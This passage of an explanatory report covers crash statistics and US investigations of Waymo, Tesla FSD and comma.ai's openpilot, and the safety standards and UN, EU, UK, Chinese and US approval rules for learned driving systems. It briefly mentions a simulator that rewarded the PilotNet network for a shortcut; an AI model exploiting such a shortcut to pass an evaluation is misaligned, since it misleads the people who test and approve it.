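IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. NHTSA is investigating 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin by cars with Avride's automated driving system, all of which raised questions about the system's competence in tasks such as changing lanes. Because Avride's mileage is not public, outsiders can't tell whether 16 is a high number.

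A crash rate can also miss serious faults. If a Waymo car stops in the road and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count toward Waymo's rate, because nothing touched the Waymo car. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it does not cover every kind of harm.

### A driver's foot on the accelerator

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state road safety officials, said people should judge driverless cars by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. Single crashes have nevertheless led to the end of whole self-driving programmes. Uber's ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars, in 2023, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Investigators can find a fault that is hidden in average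 crash rates, but they first have to establish that the software was in control.

In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had been on, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this overrode Autopilot. The pedal, rather than the software, therefore determined the car's speed.

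The word "engaged" in a crash report can cover many such cases. Companies have to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and a car at 30 m/s covers 900 metres in that time. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further fatal crashes from such federal records. Because the records are redacted, they show only that the three crashes need an explanation and that it may involve the software.

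An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect either. The agency spent more than a year investigating crashes involving a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with their phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April, after Tesla released six software updates.

### Openpilot and stopped vehicles

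The investigation most relevant to the question of physical rules began on 21 September 2026 and concerns openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which uses a neural network to interpret camera images. Owners buy a device for about $999 and connect it to their car, where it steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane while the driver supervises. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that over 30,000 vehicles have the device.

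NHTSA knows of five crashes in which cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the crashes killed three people and injured 11. The agency confirmed that the device was switched on or active in several of them. 快科技 reports in *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) that an initial review of the data suggests openpilot may not adequately detect and respond to stopped or slow vehicles in the car's lane.

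In one of the two fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 struck an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two people in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) notes that modified software may have contributed to some of the other crashes, and such versions can bypass some of openpilot's safety limits.

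The findings so far fit several explanations of the crash. The network may have learned to follow moving cars without learning that a stationary one is just as solid. The simulator failures make this plausible, and comma.ai warns that vehicles standing in the lane can impair openpilot's performance. But the network may instead have detected the vehicle too late, or the modified software may have mishandled a correct detection. The same type of crash also occurs with systems that use no machine learning. Engineers commonly programmed older radar-based cruise controls to ignore stationary echoes so that the cars would not brake for bridges and signs.

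The brakes offer yet another explanation, because comma.ai deliberately limits how hard openpilot can slow the car. Suppose that the limit were 3.5 m/s², half the value for hard braking on a dry road. A car at 30 m/s would then need

30²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 129 metres

to stop, instead of 64. If the network recognised a stopped police car perfectly at 100 metres and braked at once, the car would still hit it at √(30² − 2 × 3.5 × 100) ≈ 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. The network would have made no mistake, and the crash would look the same from outside. In every one of these cases the driver, who was supposed to be watching, also failed to brake in time.

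Five crashes are also not enough to calculate a failure rate. That would require the total number of stopped vehicles openpilot has encountered, including those it braked for correctly.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA is further along in investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, an end-to-end system that relies entirely on cameras and steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the first stage of an investigation that began in October 2024. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust.

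Tesla's cars have a system that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

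Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. It also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, so the agency believes the true number may be higher. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles.

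"Lost track of or never detected" comes much closer to describing what a network did than anything yet known about openpilot, but it leaves the cause open. Glare may have hidden the vehicle from the camera, in which case no network could have found it in the image and the remedy is another sensor. The image may also have contained enough information that the network did not use, which calls for better training.

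The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility, not the driving itself. Similarly, in tests of NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, the model's explanations sounded equally confident for clear and foggy pictures. A network that drives badly in dense fog may be acceptable if the car reliably detects the fog and slows down or alerts the driver. Tesla's warning function relies on the cameras' own pictures to detect poor visibility, so one patch of glare can cause both the driving and the warning to fail.

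### School buses and emergency scenes

Waymo's most persistent known fault, repeatedly driving past stopped school buses, has hardly any effect on its crash rate. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for a software fault. Waymo said an update had already fixed the fault in every affected car by 17 November.

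In November 2026 NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified had happened after the fix, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the update works and what is causing the later cases. These cases show that neither the company's tests nor its miles of safe driving had established that the cars would stop. The count alone does not show that the update made no difference, because the fleet has been driving far more miles since then.

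Nobody has yet published the cause. A network may have treated the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle that a car may pass, or it may have recognised the bus and the stop arm correctly and a later part of the software may have made the wrong choice. Testers could distinguish between these by showing the system the same bus twice, once with the arm folded and the lights off and once with the arm out and the lights on, and comparing each component's output.

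Regulators have complained more broadly about driverless cars getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to find fixes, saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

The complaint is about the cars' behaviour, which could have different causes in different cases. A car that blocks a fire engine may not have recognised it. The car may also have recognised the fire engine but stopped because its rules require it to stop when unsure, or because it was waiting for remote advice. In the last two cases, the behaviour that keeps the crash rate low also causes the obstruction.

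### Tracing a crash to a network

To establish that a network caused a crash, investigators need the recorded sensor data, the exact software version (including any modifications), and a record of what each component passed to the next. They can then check whether the network output the dangerous path, whether a monitor rejected it, and whether the brakes carried out the command. They can also rerun the recording through the same network, preferably on the same type of processor, since rounding differences can occasionally change a close decision.

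A replay shows what the network did but not which feature of the scene was responsible. To find that feature, investigators would have to change one thing at a time. If the network failed to brake for a stopped police car, they could remove the flashing lights in one version, replace the car with a truck of the same size in another, and make the car move slowly in a third. If the network brakes only for the moving car, they have good evidence that it depends on motion. If it brakes in none of the versions, the cause is probably something else, such as the low sun behind the car.

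Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted some or all of the text in nearly every crash description the team read. The reports recorded whether the automation had been on in the 30 seconds before impact, but not whether a person or the automation was driving at impact. The researchers want regulators to require that information, along with monthly mileage from every company.

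## Safety cases and approval rules for learned drivers

Before they sell a car, car makers try to work out how each part could fail and cause a crash, much as investigators trace a crash back to a component afterwards.

If the sensor that measures how far the driver presses the brake pedal stuck at zero, the car might not brake. Engineers who identify this hazard might require a second sensor, and require the car to detect a disagreement between the two within 50 milliseconds. They then write a test in which a technician disconnects one sensor and times the response. This process links each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a test, so an assessor can follow the links in either direction.

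This also works for ordinary software. If a program contains a rule for yielding to pedestrians, a reviewer can find it, read it and test every branch. A trained network has no such rule in its code. Its response to pedestrians depends on all its weights together, and the same weights determine its response to everything else. A network can also give a wrong output when nothing has broken. If it steers towards a pedestrian in low sun, the camera, processor and weights may all be as the engineers intended, and replacing them with identical ones would not help.

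Pavlitska and colleagues applied the traditional method to a perception network. One of the hazards they listed was a failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions, so they required reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". Testers can keep some scenarios out of the training data and test the network on them, but passing those tests does not establish that the network will handle other unseen scenarios.

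### ISO 26262 and broken parts

ISO 26262, the main standard for traditional car safety, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It requires engineers to rate every hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). A table converts the ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means that normal quality management is enough. The table, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce, amounts to adding up the three numbers:

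S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may offer the feature where it cannot steer safely. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give a result of QM, partly because a driver is supervising. If nobody could take over, controllability would be C3 and the same hazard would reach level A.

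ISO 26262 fits a learned driving system's computer better than its neural network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that components without AI, such as software that prepares the data, stay under the standard even inside an AI system. Engineers could flip single bits in the stored weights and show that the car detects the fault before it steers dangerously. That would be good evidence about damaged memory, but not about the decisions of an undamaged network.

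### ISO 21448 and hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers the cases that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light, or a driver who misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. In the hands-off example, it calls for a further risk assessment despite the QM rating, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it. Developers have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and set measurable targets for it in particular kinds of scenario.

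Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a limit of one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without such an event would support a claim that the system meets this limit. Their suggested target for the network is to judge correctly whether the road is suitable at least 99% of the time, with no more than one error in ten hours.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they are hard to reconcile. If the network makes five judgements a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. At 100 km/h, even one error in ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times the permitted rate of undesired events, so the developers would also have to show that at most one error in a thousand leads to harm. Tests of the network alone cannot establish this, because it depends on the driver,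 the road and the rest of the car.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for components that contain AI. Developers have to link each safety requirement to requirements for the data, and each data requirement back to a safety requirement. For example, if a network must stop at a completely blocked road, they should be able to point to the recordings that teach and test this. This check would have exposed the lack of such recordings for the Fail2Drive models.

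The standard also requires developers to approve a modified AI system again before it goes back into use. Repeating the overall test provides only weak evidence, as the experiments with random seeds showed. Developers would get stronger evidence by running the old and new networks on the same set of unusual scenes and examining every case where their outputs differ.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already completed the hardest step, converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, developers cannot yet do this for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to the driver in others.

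### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, centres on the safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues note that it lists non-determinism among the problems of neural networks and requires a rigorous justification for every safety claim. A developer could address non-determinism by running each recording through the driving system many times on the car's own processor and reporting how much the planned paths differ.

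A safety case starts from a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also states the context in which the claims hold. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built one for SimLingo, one of the models tested in Fail2Drive. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the context includes the CARLA simulator and a camera as the sensor. Because SimLingo can take instructions in words, one branch supports the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions, and another supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a model that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

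Another claim is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. A month later, Fail2Drive reported that, in the same simulator, SimLingo failed at every wall across the road. Safety engineers call this kind of counterargument a defeater. The developers then have to improve the model, or narrow the claim until the counterargument no longer applies.

### A safety case for stopping

Suppose that developers claim the following: "In daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before it hits any solid object in its lane." They could break the claim down like this:

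| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the object | Track tests with many objects that were not in the training data | Nobody can list every object |
| It starts to brake in time | A proof based on the braking-distance formula | The proof assumes the measured distance and the road's grip |
| The brakes work as commanded | Fault tests under ISO 26262 | Rare combinations of faults |
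| The car notices when conditions are unsuitable | Tests in fog, glare and darkness | Untested mixtures of conditions |
| All this still holds after retraining | A repeat of all the tests | Changes in behaviour that no test covers |

The first row is the weakest part. Suppose the car meets a solid object in its lane once every 10,000 kilometres, and the developers accept one such collision per million kilometres. The car may miss at most one object in a hundred. By the rule of three, 300 test objects without a miss would support this. If the developers accept only one collision per 100 million kilometres, they need 30,000 objects.

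The calculation also assumes that the test objects are a random sample of what the car will meet. In practice, testers choose objects they can think of, such as sofas and mattresses, so more tests of this kind still leave out the objects nobody thought of.

The safety case needs a second claim, tested separately, that the car does not brake hard for harmless objects.

### The United Nations rules

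Approval law is also moving towards safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted to adopt the rules on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which also recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

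The binding text was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the text would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

A manufacturer must show in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and real driving, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after approval. Simulators must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). This is sensible because NVIDIA's simulator once rewarded PilotNet for a shortcut. The rules are fairly open about how to compare the system with a human driver. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers can explain their own method, and no method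 is presumed better than another.

The UN rules contain no separate test for neural networks. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the rules as technology-neutral, so a learned planner and a hand-written one face the same standard. This may change, since the responsible working group's agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes end-to-end systems. Cars must be able to receive software updates, but another document on GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" for further work. It is therefore not yet settled internationally how much retraining requires a new approval.

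### The EU, the UK and China

The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report data from cars in use, and they set criteria for judging the traffic scenarios and the manufacturer's simulations. For software updates, the EU applies UN Regulation 156, which requires manufacturers to have an audited update process and to check whether a new version affects anything the authorities approved.

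A different UN regulation, also on EUR-Lex, covers systems that a driver supervises. It allows for the possibility that these systems may not recognise some conditions, and it keeps the driver responsible. It also separates requirements that the system must always meet from those it may not always be able to meet.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. Gardner notes that much of the detail was still to come in July 2026, and expects the technical requirements to follow the UN rules. Until the government writes those details, it is undecided how the UK will treat retrained networks.

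China's representative told the UN working group in January that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Since 2021, China's industry ministry has barred manufacturers from adding or changing automated driving functions through software updates without approval.

### The United States and the Cybercab

American manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards and do not need approval before they sell it. NHTSA can check afterwards. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A company can therefore put a retrained network on the road without federal approval. States can still impose conditions, and NHTSA can act if it suspects a defect, as it did over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

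On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an examination the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). The agency wants to see the data behind Tesla's certification and find out how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, instead petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

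The examination concerns the vehicle's certification more than its driving, and it is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules. Tesla could meet all of NHTSA's standards with a network that drives badly. Some of the standards, such as the one for brake pedals, assume a human driver. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun eight revisions of its standards, including those for pedals, wipers and mirrors, and that the old standards apply until it finishes.

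The United States could still adopt the UN template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting at least parts of the template, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

### Approval without a full specification

Critics of approving learned drivers on crash statistics argue that a low crash rate cannot replace knowledge of what a system will do. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, sets out several objections by Philip Koopman and William Widen. Total deaths could fall, but most of the remaining victims could be children or emergency workers. A careful driver could be in more danger riding in a robotaxi than driving. A software update could cause a cluster of similar crashes, which a calculation that assumes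 independent failures would not predict.

Some of these researchers' concerns are weaker now. The ITF report also says there is too little driverless mileage for a reliable comparison. Waymo's 271 million miles have largely resolved this for injuries, but not for deaths. Another concern in the report is that the driver behind may be recorded as at fault when an automated car brakes for no reason. Waymo's comparison avoids this problem by counting crashes regardless of fault.

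It would be better to know more about how the system works internally, but that knowledge is not available for the networks now in use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. It describes a trade-off in which systems built on explicit rules are often easier to verify, but learned systems cope better with large problems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems is still mainly benchmark results.

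Those who would accept statistical evidence answer that nobody can write a specification for a human driver either. According to the ITF report, authorities license people after checking their fitness, their knowledge of the rules and their driving in a practical test. These checks don't guarantee safe driving later. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps an hour, and no learner has a record of millions of miles.

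This is a good argument about the amount of evidence, but a driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. The examiner can assume, without testing it, that a learner knows a car can't pass through a sofa in the road. A regulator can't make the same assumptions about whatever a network's test leaves out, because the Fail2Drive models coped with most ordinary traffic and still drove into a brick wall. Human drivers are also personally liable for what they do, and one person's bad habit affects one car, while a fault in a network is present in the whole fleet.

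Suppose an update introduces a new kind of crash that happens once every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about as much as Waymo's, would have 40 such crashes in the first week. If the company first installed the update in only 1% of its cars, it would expect 0.4 such crashes that week, and would have a 67% chance of seeing none and missing the fault. The company would need seven and a half weeks without such a crash to rule out a fault this frequent with 95% confidence, and by then it might have another version ready.
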